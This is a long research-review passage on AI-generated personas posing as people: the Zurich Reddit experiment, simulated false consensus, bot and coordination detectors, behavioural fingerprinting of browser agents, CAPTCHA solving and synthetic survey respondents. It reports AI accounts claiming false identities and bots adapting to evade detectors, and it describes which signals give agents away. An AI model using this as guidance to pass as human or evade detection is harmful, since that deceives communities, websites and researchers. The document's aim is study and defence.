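Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that the forum's moderators then told its users about the experiment and wrote, "We think this was wrong". Reddit announced "formal legal demands". According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the researchers replied that a university ethics committee had approved the work and that it could help protect communities from malicious uses of AI. They acknowledged that the moderators saw the study as an unwelcome intrusion. The technology site The Decoder counted 1,783 AI comments and reported that the moderators feared publication would encourage more such experiments. The ethics committee considered the data important, but the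 team decided not to publish the results.

*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later analysis of the comments, lists the community's objections that users had not consented, that the researchers had personalised arguments without permission, and that the accounts had claimed false identities, including professions and experiences of trauma. Inventing a trauma is deceptive even when a person does it, so a rule about conduct covers it without mentioning AI. But the forum also prohibited undisclosed automation, so an undisclosed AI account would have broken the rules even if it had argued honestly and claimed no identity. When a community requires participants to be human, concealing AI authorship is itself misconduct, and a platform cannot ignore who wrote the words.

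### Perceived agreement and trust

None of these experiments measured synthetic consensus. The Zurich study counted individual changes of mind, and Velez and colleagues tested one chatbot per person. Adding up small effects would not show how much a synthetic consensus sways people, because a false majority might have no influence until it was large enough to look like a majority.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, found such a threshold in a simulation where language models also played the public. They created 200 simulated people from real Reddit profiles and added agents that argued against the majority. On abortion, 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, and opinion began to shift with 40. With 80 agents, opposition rose by 12.5 points on abortion and 33.2 on capitalism, but only 0.5 on feminism. When the agents left early,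 opinion mostly returned to its previous course, but when they stayed for 30 rounds, some of the change persisted.

In a smaller simulation, one agent among 50 simulated people raised opposition from 10% to 43% when everyone could see its posts. Wide visibility could therefore make up for a small number of personas, which fits what OpenAI observed about accounts with many followers. But models that imitate Reddit users may be easier or harder to sway than real users, so these thresholds don't show how many personas it would take to influence a real forum.

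Experiments with real people come closer, though they examine groups of AI agents rather than agents that pass for people. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tested whether people would conform by having some participants debate alongside a second agent that gave way to the persuader's arguments. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) placed each participant in a chat with three agents, which all disagreed with the participant, mostly agreed, or gradually changed sides. The researchers recorded opinions and confidence after each round.

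*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes mixed earlier findings on such groups. Several AI personas that shared a participant's identity could increase donations or influence views on social issues, but one study suggests that people don't treat agreement among AI systems as a sign of reliability, because they see AI as a tool. If so, hiding that the speakers are machines could make their agreement more influential, and authorship would matter more than the fourth view implies.

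There is even less evidence on trust in real people. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing aid for online mental health support, reports participants' fear that once such tools were common, people would suspect even replies written by humans, but this was an expectation rather than a measured change in trust. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine hearing from a human campaigner or an AI chatbot. It separated objections to persuasion from objections to AI, but did not test whether people became more suspicious of one another. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators may even welcome exposure, because it gives people a reason to doubt everyone, including real users falsely accused of being bots.

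A direct test would compare similar communities with and without simulated personas, then ask members how many people share each view and how much they trust one another. Doing this secretly would repeat the Zurich team's problem with consent. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers for a private network, as the University of Notre Dame did, and tell them that some groups might contain bots. The warning would reduce trust, but equally in every group, so researchers could attribute any remaining difference to the personas.

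Until such results exist, the case for policing coordination doesn't depend on a large measured effect on opinion, because one operator pretending to be many people deceives readers regardless. Enforcement is difficult, however. The Regulatory Review's *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (2026) argues that AI has removed many of the repetitive patterns that used to expose fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues still want platforms to search for unusual coordination, but they admit that operators will adapt and that genuine grassroots campaigns can produce similar bursts of activity. A platform that ignores authorship therefore still has to establish whether accounts are independent, and a mistake could silence real people who agree with each other.

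## Whether accounts and networks of accounts can be exposed

Investigators can examine an account's profile, contacts and history of activity as well as its posts. The account may also resemble other accounts in ways that no single post reveals. Some detectors score each account separately, while others search for groups of accounts that are too similar to be independent.

### What a detector measures about an account

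Detectors of older social bots looked for very frequent posting, regular hours and unusual patterns of contacts, as Trokhymovych and colleagues note in their review of the field. Newer detectors add measures of repetition and of the text itself. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE-Bot*, combine three sets of measurements:

- The profile, including the name, biography, creation date, settings, and counts of followers, posts and likes.
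- The order of actions. Software writes one letter for each original post, repost or reply, then compresses the resulting string. A repetitive history shrinks more than a varied one.
- The text. Two text detectors estimate how likely it is that a model wrote each post, and the software summarises these scores for the whole account.

A neural network then learns from labelled accounts which combinations of measurements indicate a bot. Its quality depends heavily on those accounts, and very few labelled collections exist for language-model bots.

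### The fox8 botnet

The best-known collection of AI-powered bot accounts was found because an operator didn't filter out ChatGPT's refusals. ChatGPT refused some requests with a stock phrase that identified it as an AI language model, and the bots posted these refusals as tweets. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for the phrase and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. They checked 100 of the accounts and judged that about three quarters belonged to people quoting ChatGPT. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, including fox8.news, so they collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three.

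Many accounts in the fox8 botnet looked plausible individually. Most were more than seven years old, and many posted selfies that the operator had stolen. The connections between them were much more suspicious. The accounts averaged about 14 followers inside the network, and most were close to that figure, whereas follower counts among real people vary far more. Two fox8 accounts were also about 12 times as likely to have exchanged a reply as two other accounts that had posted the same phrase. Text detectors of the time could not reliably tell the botnet's tweets from people's.

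Yang and Menczer combined the 1,140 bots with 1,140 human accounts to create Fox8-23, the collection on which Trokhymovych and colleagues tested their text detectors. The human accounts came from four older collections, with tweets from years before ChatGPT. A model is therefore unlikely to have written those tweets, but the two halves of Fox8-23 also differ in period and subject as a result. Most of the bots' biographies mention topics such as cryptocurrencies and blockchains, so a detector could score well partly by recognising cryptocurrency enthusiasts.

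### Tests on newer bots

TRACE-Bot correctly classified 98.5% of the test accounts from Fox8-23. However, Wang and colleagues split the accounts at random, so the detector had trained on about 680 accounts from the same botnet. The test shows that it can recognise more fox8 accounts, but not that it would recognise another operator's bots. The published rates also imply that it wrongly flagged 4 of 228 people as bots. At that rate, if 1% of accounts were machines, only about 36% of its flags would be right.

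The second test used BotSim-24, which comes from BotSim, a simulation in which language models control the bots. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) reports that detectors trained on older collections lose accuracy on these bots. Wang and colleagues' comparison also shows large differences between detector designs. BotMoE was 93% accurate on Fox8-23 but 66% on BotSim-24, and SEBot fell from 93% to 60%. CACL fell only from 98% to 97%, and TRACE-Bot reached 97.5%.

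TRACE-Bot did no better with all its measurements than with the profile alone, which gave 98.5% accuracy on Fox8-23 and 99% on BotSim-24. Behaviour alone gave 88% and 55%. The people in Fox8-23 come from older data and the bots in BotSim-24 come from a simulation, so the profiles of people and bots may differ for reasons that would not apply on a live platform. This is a simpler explanation than real operators being bad at inventing profiles, though that may also be true.

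Trokhymovych and colleagues' June 2026 study made more convincing use of Fox8-23, because its detectors were trained only on imitations of Reddit and Telegram users, not on fox8 accounts. Averaging over all of an account's available posts, instead of 20, raised the AUROC from about 0.97 to 0.989. The study also shows how an operator can make detection harder. When the imitating model was given the user's contributions to five similar discussions as well as a description of the user, the best detector's AUROC on single messages fell from 0.986 to 0.953.

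An operator can also let bots adapt to a detector. The 80 bots in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* adapted through reinforcement learning, which trains software by rewarding successful actions. The software controlling them decided when each bot would post, follow, like or stay inactive. It received rewards for gaining followers and shifting opinions, and penalties when a detector suspended a bot.

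Existing detectors that had not seen these bots were at most 56% accurate. Participants' reports were 65% accurate when the researchers gave more weight to the more accurate reporters, although a platform could weight reports this way only if it had checked earlier ones. After training on accounts from the experiment, a combination of detectors reached 78%, and adding the human reports raised this to 80%.

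That last gain amounts to only a few accounts. The published rates imply that both combinations caught 54 of the 80 bots, and that human reports reduced the number of people wrongly flagged from 11 to 8, out of 86 active participants. At those rates, if machines made up 1% of accounts, about 7% of the accounts flagged by the combined system would be machines. But people and detectors tended to find different bots, so a larger experiment might show a clearer benefit from combining them.

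### How coordination detection works

Judging accounts one at a time misses evidence like the fox8 accounts' shared websites. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a general method for finding such connections. It assumes that real users act fairly independently, so a surprising lack of independence suggests coordination. The method needs no accounts already labelled as bots, and it can expose accounts run by human employees as well as by software. One cluster consisted of six Twitter accounts that passed seven usernames among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts had apparently tried to raise money from both Trump's supporters and his opponents.

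The method works as follows:

1. Choose a trace that a campaign might leave. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (2025) uses five: the same reposts, the same links, the same hashtags, similar wording, and quick reposts from the same source.
2. Record how often each account used each item, and give rare items more weight. A common weight is ln(1 + N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that used the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a link that 5,000 of them posted has a weight of 1.1, and a link that only ten posted has a weight of 6.9.
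3. Compare every pair of accounts. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 0 if two accounts have no items in common and 1 if they use the same items in the same proportions.
4. Discard the matches that chance could explain.
5. Connect the remaining pairs and look for clusters, which a person should then inspect.

Suppose 10,000 accounts each post 20 different links, chosen at random from a pool of 10,000 links. Each link one account posts has a 20 in 10,000 chance of also being posted by a given other account, so two accounts share 20 × 20 ÷ 10,000 = 0.04 links on average. But 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so some pairs will share several links by chance.

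| Links in common | Pairs expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1.9 million |
| 2 | about 35,000 |
| 3 | about 380 |
| 4 | about 3 |
| 5 | 0.01 |

Flagging every pair of accounts with three links in common would accuse hundreds of innocent pairs, while requiring five would almost never flag an innocent pair. If an operator's 50 agents each take 20 links from the same list of 60, two agents share 6.7 links on average, and about nine in ten of their 1,225 pairs have at least five in common. The whole group would appear as one dense cluster, even if every account looked normal by itself.

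If each agent instead posts one campaign link and 19 random ones, nearly every pair of agents will have only that one link in common, too few to meet the threshold of five. Comparing exact words won't connect the agents either if they word their posts differently, as Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to do.

The agents must still have something in common to serve one purpose. In this example, about 70 accounts post the campaign's page, while 20 post a typical page. An investigator can see that the page is unusually popular, but a genuine news story could be just as popular. If the agents promote different pages, they must still support the same candidate, product or claim, so a detector has to compare the meaning of their posts or look for shared infrastructure.

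### Busy accounts and popular topics

Accounts can share many of the same links without coordinating. Two football fans will link to many of the same match reports, and very active accounts overlap more than quiet ones. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) estimate how much similarity such ordinary causes would produce. They preserve how active the accounts are and how popular each item is but randomise who posted what, then compare each real pair of accounts with 100,000 random pairs.

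In data from a Cuban influence operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of random comparisons were as similar for the less active pair, which made the match suspicious, but more than 90% were for the busier pair, so that match gave no reason for suspicion. When two accounts each use 500 hashtags, chance alone typically produces a similarity above 0.9. A fixed threshold would therefore flag many people just for posting a lot.

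Silva and colleagues tested eight ways of combining evidence from reposts, hashtags and links on nine influence operations that platforms had identified. The best method had an average AUROC of about 0.75, but its results ranged from 1.00 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one, where it usually ranked ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the operation's. About half of the operations' accounts were too inactive to receive a score.

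Combining several traces helps only if a campaign leaves more than one. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) describes merging networks from five traces into a single network, but finds no pair of accounts that coordinated through more than one trace.

### Campaigns with known members

Antonakaki and Ioannidis created a test in which they knew which accounts belonged to a campaign. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, which broadcast to subscribers, during the conflicts in Gaza and Iran in 2025. They then inserted fictional campaigns of 5 to 20 channels into the data without posting anything on Telegram. A language model gave each channel ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four posts that promoted an invented claim.

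The table shows the AUROC of five detectors against a campaign that suited them and against a more difficult one.

| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | Harder campaign | What made it harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36–0.53 | Each channel used its own wording |
| Shared links | 1.00 | No useful signal | Posts contained no links |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 | 0.42–0.54 | Posts were spread over six hours |
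| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 | 0.74–0.80 | Claims contained no distinctive names |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | 0.87–0.94 | One vague campaign post a day instead of four |

Comparing the meaning of posts was by far the most robust approach. It worked even when half of the channels wrote in Russian and half in English, and it found every campaign with four posts a day. But an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.94 was not enough to find the quiet campaigns in practice, because on average at most one of the ten channels that the detector ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

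Lowering the threshold to catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign also flagged about 17% of ordinary channels. With ten campaign channels among roughly 200, that would be about eight correct flags and 32 false ones. The detector wrongly flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 16% of pro-Russian ones, 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones, and no Israeli ones. These percentages are rough because some groups contained only a few channels. Channels that relay the same news agencies naturally resemble a campaign. A platform that acted on such scores could therefore silence some political communities much more than others.

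The campaigns were invented and had only two weeks of history. Real operators may use older accounts, combine several methods or change tactics after a suspension. But the detectors could not use evidence that a platform might have, such as shared internet addresses.

### Agents that coordinate without instructions

An operator may not need to organise agents in detail. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network with 40 ordinary agents and ten campaign agents. The campaign agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, but nobody told them how to work together. In one version they did not know who their teammates were, in another they did, and in a third they also discussed and chose a strategy every five rounds.

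| Measure | Ordinary agents | Campaign agents with a common goal | Also told who their teammates were | Also discussed strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning between posts | 0.61–0.63 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Similarity of reposts | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Share of campaign agents' reposts that went to teammates | – | 82% | 96% | 94% |

Knowing who their teammates were was enough to make the agents repost one another almost exclusively. Some explained that they repeated a message because it had already done well or because it supported a teammate. In the third version, they arrived at familiar propaganda tactics, such as consistent slogans and mutual promotion.

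Agents that receive only a goal leave strong traces, which makes them easier to detect. But the similarity of their posts is weak evidence of coordination, because it was already 0.89 when the agents did not know their teammates. Most of that similarity may come from the shared instruction to promote one candidate. Also, nobody had asked the agents to avoid detection.

Campaigns can also be harder to detect when the ordinary accounts around them are simulated. Besides adding campaigns to real data, Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulation of Telegram in which a downloadable model wrote for 100 channels based on real ones. None of the five detectors had an AUROC above 0.63 in the simulation. One reason was that campaign channels published more cover posts than in the first test, which diluted the evidence. A bigger reason was that the ordinary channels were about 40 times as similar in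 meaning as real channels, by the detector's own measure, so the whole network looked like a campaign.

In each of two simulation runs, 15 ordinary channels adopted the campaign's claims and repeated them in their own words, and the meaning detector flagged 11 of them. This is only modest evidence that it singled them out, because it flagged more than half of all ordinary channels. On a real platform, though, people persuaded by a campaign would also post more like its members, and content alone may not show who influenced whom.

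### Missing labels and missing data

Nobody has a complete list of the coordinated accounts on a live platform. Researchers usually rely on accounts that a platform has removed, but these show only what the platform was able to find. If its staff look for shared links, a detector that also looks for shared links will do well on the published cases. Any operation they missed may end up among the accounts labeled ordinary, where a correct flag counts as a false positive. The labels also identify which accounts belonged to an operation but, as Silva and colleagues point out, not which of them coordinated directly with each other.

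Simulations provide exact labels, but their accounts may be unrealistic, as in the simulated Telegram. Adding known campaigns to real data is a useful compromise because it keeps the variety of real users, but some of the real accounts may belong to undiscovered campaigns.

Access to data is also getting worse. In 2023, Yang and Menczer could search old tweets and download the fox8 accounts' follower lists through Twitter's official interface. Trokhymovych and colleagues report that platforms now make it difficult to get information about accounts beyond their posts, one reason their detectors use only text. An outside researcher may therefore lack the evidence about contacts that made fox8 so conspicuous. Telegram does not publish data on the accounts it removes, so outsiders have no official cases there to test a detector on.

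## Whether behaviour on a website separates people from agents

A website's owner can collect evidence without depending on a platform, because every visitor connects to the owner's server and most run the page's code in a browser. The owner can therefore study how visitors act as well as what they write. This matters for detecting agents that open accounts, fill in forms or shop, since many of their visits leave hardly any text to analyse.

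### What a website can observe

A website can record four kinds of evidence about a visitor:

- The network address shows where the connection comes from, such as a home or a data centre.
- Connection details come from the first message of an encrypted connection, in which the visitor's software lists the encryption methods it supports. Different programs send different lists.
- Browser traits include the browser's version, screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores.
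- Behaviour is a time-stamped record of key presses, scrolling, mouse movements and clicks, which a script collects while the visitor uses the page.

The first three kinds describe the visitor's equipment, and a website has them almost as soon as the page loads. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested how well they identify a visitor. Early in 2026, the researchers sent six AI agents and several older automation programs to decoy websites, and also visited the sites themselves. They then used a classifier to identify each visitor as a person or a particular program. It was right 60% of the time from the network address alone, 45% from the connection details alone, 93% from browser traits alone, and 99% from all three together.

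Agents that run in a company's data centre are the easiest to recognise. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported 13 processor cores and the same unusual screen size. Some data-centre agents reached the websites through home connections, though, so their addresses looked ordinary. An agent on the user's own computer shares the user's network address and often the user's browser. Claude's browser extension produced the same connection details as a person using Chrome on the same machine.

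The 99% figure is little evidence of how well the method would work on the general public, because the only people in the test were the researchers, using two Linux computers. It is mainly evidence that these programs differed from one another and from those two computers.

### Why CAPTCHAs lost their force

Websites have long relied on CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. *CaptchaMind* (2026) reports that the best agents solved only about 40% of the puzzles in a 2025 benchmark. Song, Su and colleagues tested eight models on ten other kinds of puzzle in *HLL* (June 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% on average and GPT-5.4 solved 70%. Four of the models read every distorted text correctly. The two benchmarks contain different puzzles, so the difference between 40% and 90% isn't an exact measure of progress.

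An operator doesn't need a leading commercial model either. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small downloadable model on 20 kinds of puzzle, which raised its success rate from 11% to 72%. Two people solved 94% of the same puzzles. At those rates, a website that refused every visitor who failed one puzzle would stop 28% of this model's visits and 6% of people's. If machines made 1% of visits, only about 5% of the refused visits would be from machines.

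Fayolle and colleagues tested seven defences that websites use, including two CAPTCHA systems and Cloudflare's free protections. Two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude for Chrome and the open-source OpenClaw, passed all seven and two combinations of them. The most effective CAPTCHA stopped most of the other agents, but an operator whose agent fails can pay people to solve the puzzles.

Puzzles are harder for agents when a website checks how they are solved. Models succeeded less often when Song and colleagues also required clicks and drags consistent with a genuine solution. A website can check a visitor's behaviour in the same way throughout a visit, without a puzzle.

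### The FP-Agent experiment

Wang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this idea with FP-Agent, a classifier they described in May 2026. They built a decoy website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and reading and answering a forum thread. Each visitor received a separate copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew which visitor had produced each recording.

The study tested seven agents. Five were commercial products (OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, and Manus), and two were open source (Browser Use and Skyvern). Each agent completed 1,000 trials, divided equally among the three tasks. For comparison, 56 undergraduates using their own computers provided recordings of 546 tasks.

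From each recording, the researchers calculated 418 browser features and 50 behavioural ones. They trained classifiers on 80% of the recordings and tested them on the rest. The table shows the F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. For the last column, they trained the classifiers on two tasks and tested them on the third.

| Features | Agents only | Agents and people | Task absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
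| Browser traits | 0.80 | 0.82 | – |
| Behaviour | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.63–0.80 |
| Both | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.93–0.97 |

Browser traits were poor at telling the agents apart because they mostly described the computer. Atlas, Browser Use and Claude had identical traits on the same Mac, so the classifier labelled all three as Atlas, the agent it had seen most often with those traits. No student shared a set of traits with an agent, but Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents could overlap in practice. An agent installed on someone's own laptop may well have the same browser traits as its owner.

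The agents' behaviour differed much more, starting with typing. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text, while Claude normally filled in a whole field at once. Browser Use, Skyvern and Manus pressed individual keys, but unnaturally fast. Even Manus, the slowest of the three, had average timings equivalent to about 220 words a minute. The students typed far more slowly and irregularly, and often pressed the next key before releasing the last one.

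The agents scrolled in jumps, either straight to the element they needed or in a series of short bursts. The students generally scrolled for longer and more variably, although ChatGPT Agent exceeded their averages for both distance and duration. Mouse movement was among the clearest differences. A student's pointer moved across the page in a curve, while an agent's pointer appeared at the target at the moment of the click.

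Combining traits and behaviour can also expose contradictions. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported running on a Mac but pasted with the keyboard shortcut for Windows and Linux. Neither fact is suspicious alone, but few Mac users would paste that way.

### How far the perfect score carries

The behavioural classifier did worse on unfamiliar tasks, as the last column of the table shows. Its score fell to 0.63 on flight bookings when it was trained only on shopping and forums. Browser traits made up for most of the loss, but the agents ran on the same computers in every task, so the classifier may partly have been detecting the researchers' equipment. The scores also count confusing one agent with another as an error, so they don't show how often the classifier labelled a person as an agent.

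The test included only about 109 human recordings, so finding no errors among them is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, if agents made 1% of visits and the detector caught them all, only about a quarter of the visits it flagged would come from agents. Each student also completed several tasks, and Wang and colleagues do not report keeping all of a student's recordings in either the training set or the test set. The classifier may therefore have been tested on students whose behaviour was already in its training data.

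Detection also takes time. Performance levelled off after about one minute with both kinds of features and after about three minutes with behaviour alone. A visitor who makes one purchase and leaves may not provide that much evidence, just as a single short post contains little text for a detector to analyse.

Wang and colleagues also ran the seven agents against Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself, and the other six completed their tasks. FP-Agent, by contrast, recognised all seven.

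A website owner who relied on Cloudflare's free controls would have missed most of these agents, but this comparison doesn't establish that FP-Agent is the better detector in general. FP-Agent had trained on the same seven agents performing the same tasks, while Cloudflare has to protect millions of sites. The free controls were also designed mostly for programs that collect web pages, and Cloudflare sells more advanced protection.

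### Where the difference comes from

In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) found that the signal for detecting agents came from the automation software between the model and the browser. They also designed several features to capture pauses while the model decides what to do, but none of them was necessary.

Most agents use software such as Playwright, which can make a browser click a button directly. A person has to move a mouse to the button, and the browser registers many small movements on the way. Few or none of these movements precede an agent's click. A simple script that uses the same software can produce the same pattern, so the missing movements are evidence of automation, but not of a language model.

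Choudhary and colleagues recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright. They compared these with sessions from a public collection of people solving CAPTCHAs and with simulated data for older kinds of bot. Of four detectors trained only to separate people from older bots, one caught all the agents and the other three classified 30% to 39% of them as human. When the researchers added a separate category for agents, every detector they trained caught all the agents in the test.

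They then tried 9,401 combinations of up to five features and separately removed features one by one. Two features, the rate of mouse-movement events and how much click length varied, were enough to catch every agent without labelling anyone else as one. The detector also caught all 524 sessions in which the agent's pointer followed paths recorded from real people, because the automation software still produced the events.

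In the search, a classifier that used only one feature detected every agent, but only because it labelled every visitor as an agent. A 100% detection rate alone therefore doesn't show that a detector can tell people from agents.

The human and agent sessions came from different websites and involved different activities, which weakens the evidence. Removing the features most closely tied to the activity, such as typing speed, did not affect the detection of agents, but other differences between the two sources could still have contributed to the result. All the agent sessions also came from one model and one automation tool.

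### What happens when the tools change

If the signal comes from automation software, it could weaken when developers change that software, even if the models stay the same. Choudhary and colleagues expect their detector to miss agents that send input through the operating system, though they did not test this.

In an early test, *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) recorded 720 visits to a shopping site by 12 people, three kinds of agent and six kinds of simpler bot. One agent worked from screenshots, and one bot sent mouse and keyboard input through the operating system. Four classifiers each judged 600 of the visits, and none mistook a person for a machine or the reverse. Their only errors were in telling agents from bots.

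So a change of tools doesn't automatically make an agent look human. However, the classifiers had trained on the same programs, and the test included only 24 human visits, by four people. The classifiers made no errors on those visits, which is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 12%.

Other results suggest that today's differences are not permanent. In FP-Agent, Claude switched from filling in whole fields to pressing individual keys when instructed to, although it pressed them faster than a person could. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, identified six agents, people and older web crawlers with 100% accuracy in a laboratory test. Mouse movement helped distinguish Claude from Gemini in that test, so the absence of movement in FP-Agent does not hold for all agents. Fayolle and colleagues saw several tools change noticeably within four months.

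Imitating a person is still difficult. Fayolle and colleagues found that some agents' "stealth" modes often made them easier to detect, by creating combinations of traits that real browsers rarely have. In *Introducing Precursor*, Cloudflare engineers Elmore and Wolters argue that behaviour is hardest to fake over a long visit, because a bot has to consistently reproduce how the wrist, reaction time and a slight tremor affect human movement. This is plausible, but Cloudflare sells the detector, and the announcement gives no error rates.

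Operators of deceptive personas have a strong reason to imitate the unsteady movements of a human hand, which developers of honest agents mostly lack. If imitation improves, behavioural detectors may therefore keep catching harmless shopping assistants long after they start missing the agents that websites most want to stop.

### People who resemble agents

The people in these studies were undergraduates, CAPTCHA solvers, a dozen people at one institute and the researchers themselves. None of the studies reports results for people who use assistive software, although they are especially likely to resemble agents. Many blind people navigate with a keyboard and a screen reader, so they may produce no mouse movements. Dictation software can insert a whole sentence at once, as agents that paste text do. Some agents also read a page through its accessibility tree, a description of its buttons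 and text that browsers provide for assistive software.

Suppose a website has 10,000 visitors, of whom 100 are agents and 200 are people who never use a mouse. A detector that flagged everyone without mouse movements might catch all the agents, but two thirds of its flags would be wrong. Its false positive rate would be only 2%, but the errors would all fall on the same 200 people, who would be flagged again on every other website that used the detector.

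A better detector would combine several features. Developers could also include assistive software in the training data, but they would first have to recruit enough people who use different kinds of it. Until then, an extra check that a visitor can complete does less harm than an automatic block. A visual puzzle is a poor choice because it may exclude the same people.

### The privacy cost

To find a few agents by their behaviour, a website has to record every visitor. Cloudflare began offering this kind of detection, called Precursor, to all its customers on 13 July 2026, according to *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (Cloudflare, 2026). Precursor adds a script to a website's pages that records pointer movement, keyboard activity and whether the page is visible, and it evaluates the visitor until the visit ends. Cloudflare's *Precursor* documentation describes one mode that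 only monitors visitors and another that can lower their score or make them pass a new check partway through a visit.

Elmore and Wolters say that Precursor records the timing of key presses but not which keys a visitor presses. They add that Cloudflare neither shows the behavioural data to its customers nor links it to user accounts or lasting profiles. These limits protect passwords and private messages. Even so, CyberInsider's *Cloudflare expands behavioral tracking to fight AI bots, says user privacy protected* calls the system a significant expansion of monitoring in visitors' browsers.

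Timing can also be personal information. Researchers have long used typing rhythm and mouse movement to recognise individuals. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people, which found that browsing habits removed 78% to 85% of a person's anonymity within the first minute of a new session. A company could therefore use the data that separates people from agents to recognise individuals too. Whether it does depends on how long it keeps the data and whether it links visits, and visitors cannot easily check either.

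Recording visitors' behaviour is easier to justify at a bank's login page than on a news site, where a visitor may have good reasons to read anonymously. A website could delete the raw data once it has made a decision. It could also limit the recording to sensitive pages, but the detector would then have less evidence.

### Honest agents

A website that recognises an agent must still decide whether to admit it. A ban on all agents, or on those without a Web Bot Auth signature, could exclude someone who cannot use a mouse and relies on an agent to book a train ticket, even if the detector made no mistakes.

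Some websites will want to admit agents but keep out simpler forms of automation. Xu and Li designed a reversed CAPTCHA, which a language model can pass easily and a simple script cannot. The visitor must read a report of roughly 800 words and answer a question about it. Eight models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, while two simple scripts managed 21% and 4%. Each answer takes a little computing time, which matters to someone sending a million junk requests but hardly affects a customer buying one ticket. However, an operator could use a model to pass the test once and then let a script do the rest, unless the website limits what each pass allows.

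Behaviour is also weak evidence of where a visitor's words come from. An employee who copies a model's answers into a form by hand moves the mouse like anyone else, so a detector based on mouse movement would classify the visit as human, even if every opinion in the form came from a simulated persona.

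## Whether online surveys can keep out simulated respondents

A survey tests every part of a simulated persona at once, because the respondent has to give consistent opinions, write text and operate a web page. Researchers can also compare the results with answers that are known to be human because they were collected either in a laboratory or before language models were widely available.

### Why paid surveys attract simulated respondents

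Many researchers recruit from online panels, which are groups of people paid to take surveys through companies such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, estimates that a commercial model can complete a typical survey for about $0.05, while a standard survey might pay $1.50. Someone with many accounts could make a living from the difference, and a government or campaign might accept a loss to change a poll's results.

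Survey fraud is older than language models, and bad answers can come from people as well as machines. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation of MTurk respondents with a history of poor data. 96% of them used the Indian-English names for pictured items such as an aubergine, so they were probably people in India.

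Researchers try to filter out bad data with attention checks, questions that anyone who reads carefully will answer correctly. A check might tell the respondent to select the leftmost option. These questions catch people who click without reading, but not language models, which process the full text of every question.

### Westwood's synthetic respondent

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built a synthetic respondent from OpenAI's o4-mini model and published the results in PNAS in November 2025. Each persona it adopted had an age, gender, race, education, income, home state and party, and a memory of its earlier answers. A general prompt of about 500 words told the model to answer as that person, without guidance on particular questions. Separate software read the survey page and could enter the answers.

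Westwood gave 20 attention checks to 300 personas. The personas passed all but ten of the 6,000 trials (99.8%). Their answers were also consistent with one another. Average rent rose from $591 a month in the lowest income bracket to $2,154 in the highest, and personas over 65 reported having children but spending no time at children's sports events. The personas declined 98% of tasks that are easy for a model but hard for most people, such as quoting the American constitution. But they named 75% of state capitals correctly, which Westwood considers unrealistically high.

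To save time, Westwood generated these answers without the software that enters them into a web page. The 99.8% result therefore shows that attention checks don't stop a language model, but it doesn't show whether a website could have recognised the agent by its typing or mouse movements. Westwood also didn't test whether the agent could join a panel and stay in it.

Westwood then told the personas to favour one party. Without this instruction, 38% supported the Republican candidate in the 2028 presidential election. Support rose to 97% when they were told to favour Republicans and fell to 1% when they were told to favour Democrats. The personas still reported roughly the same party affiliations, so their profiles showed no sign of the instruction.

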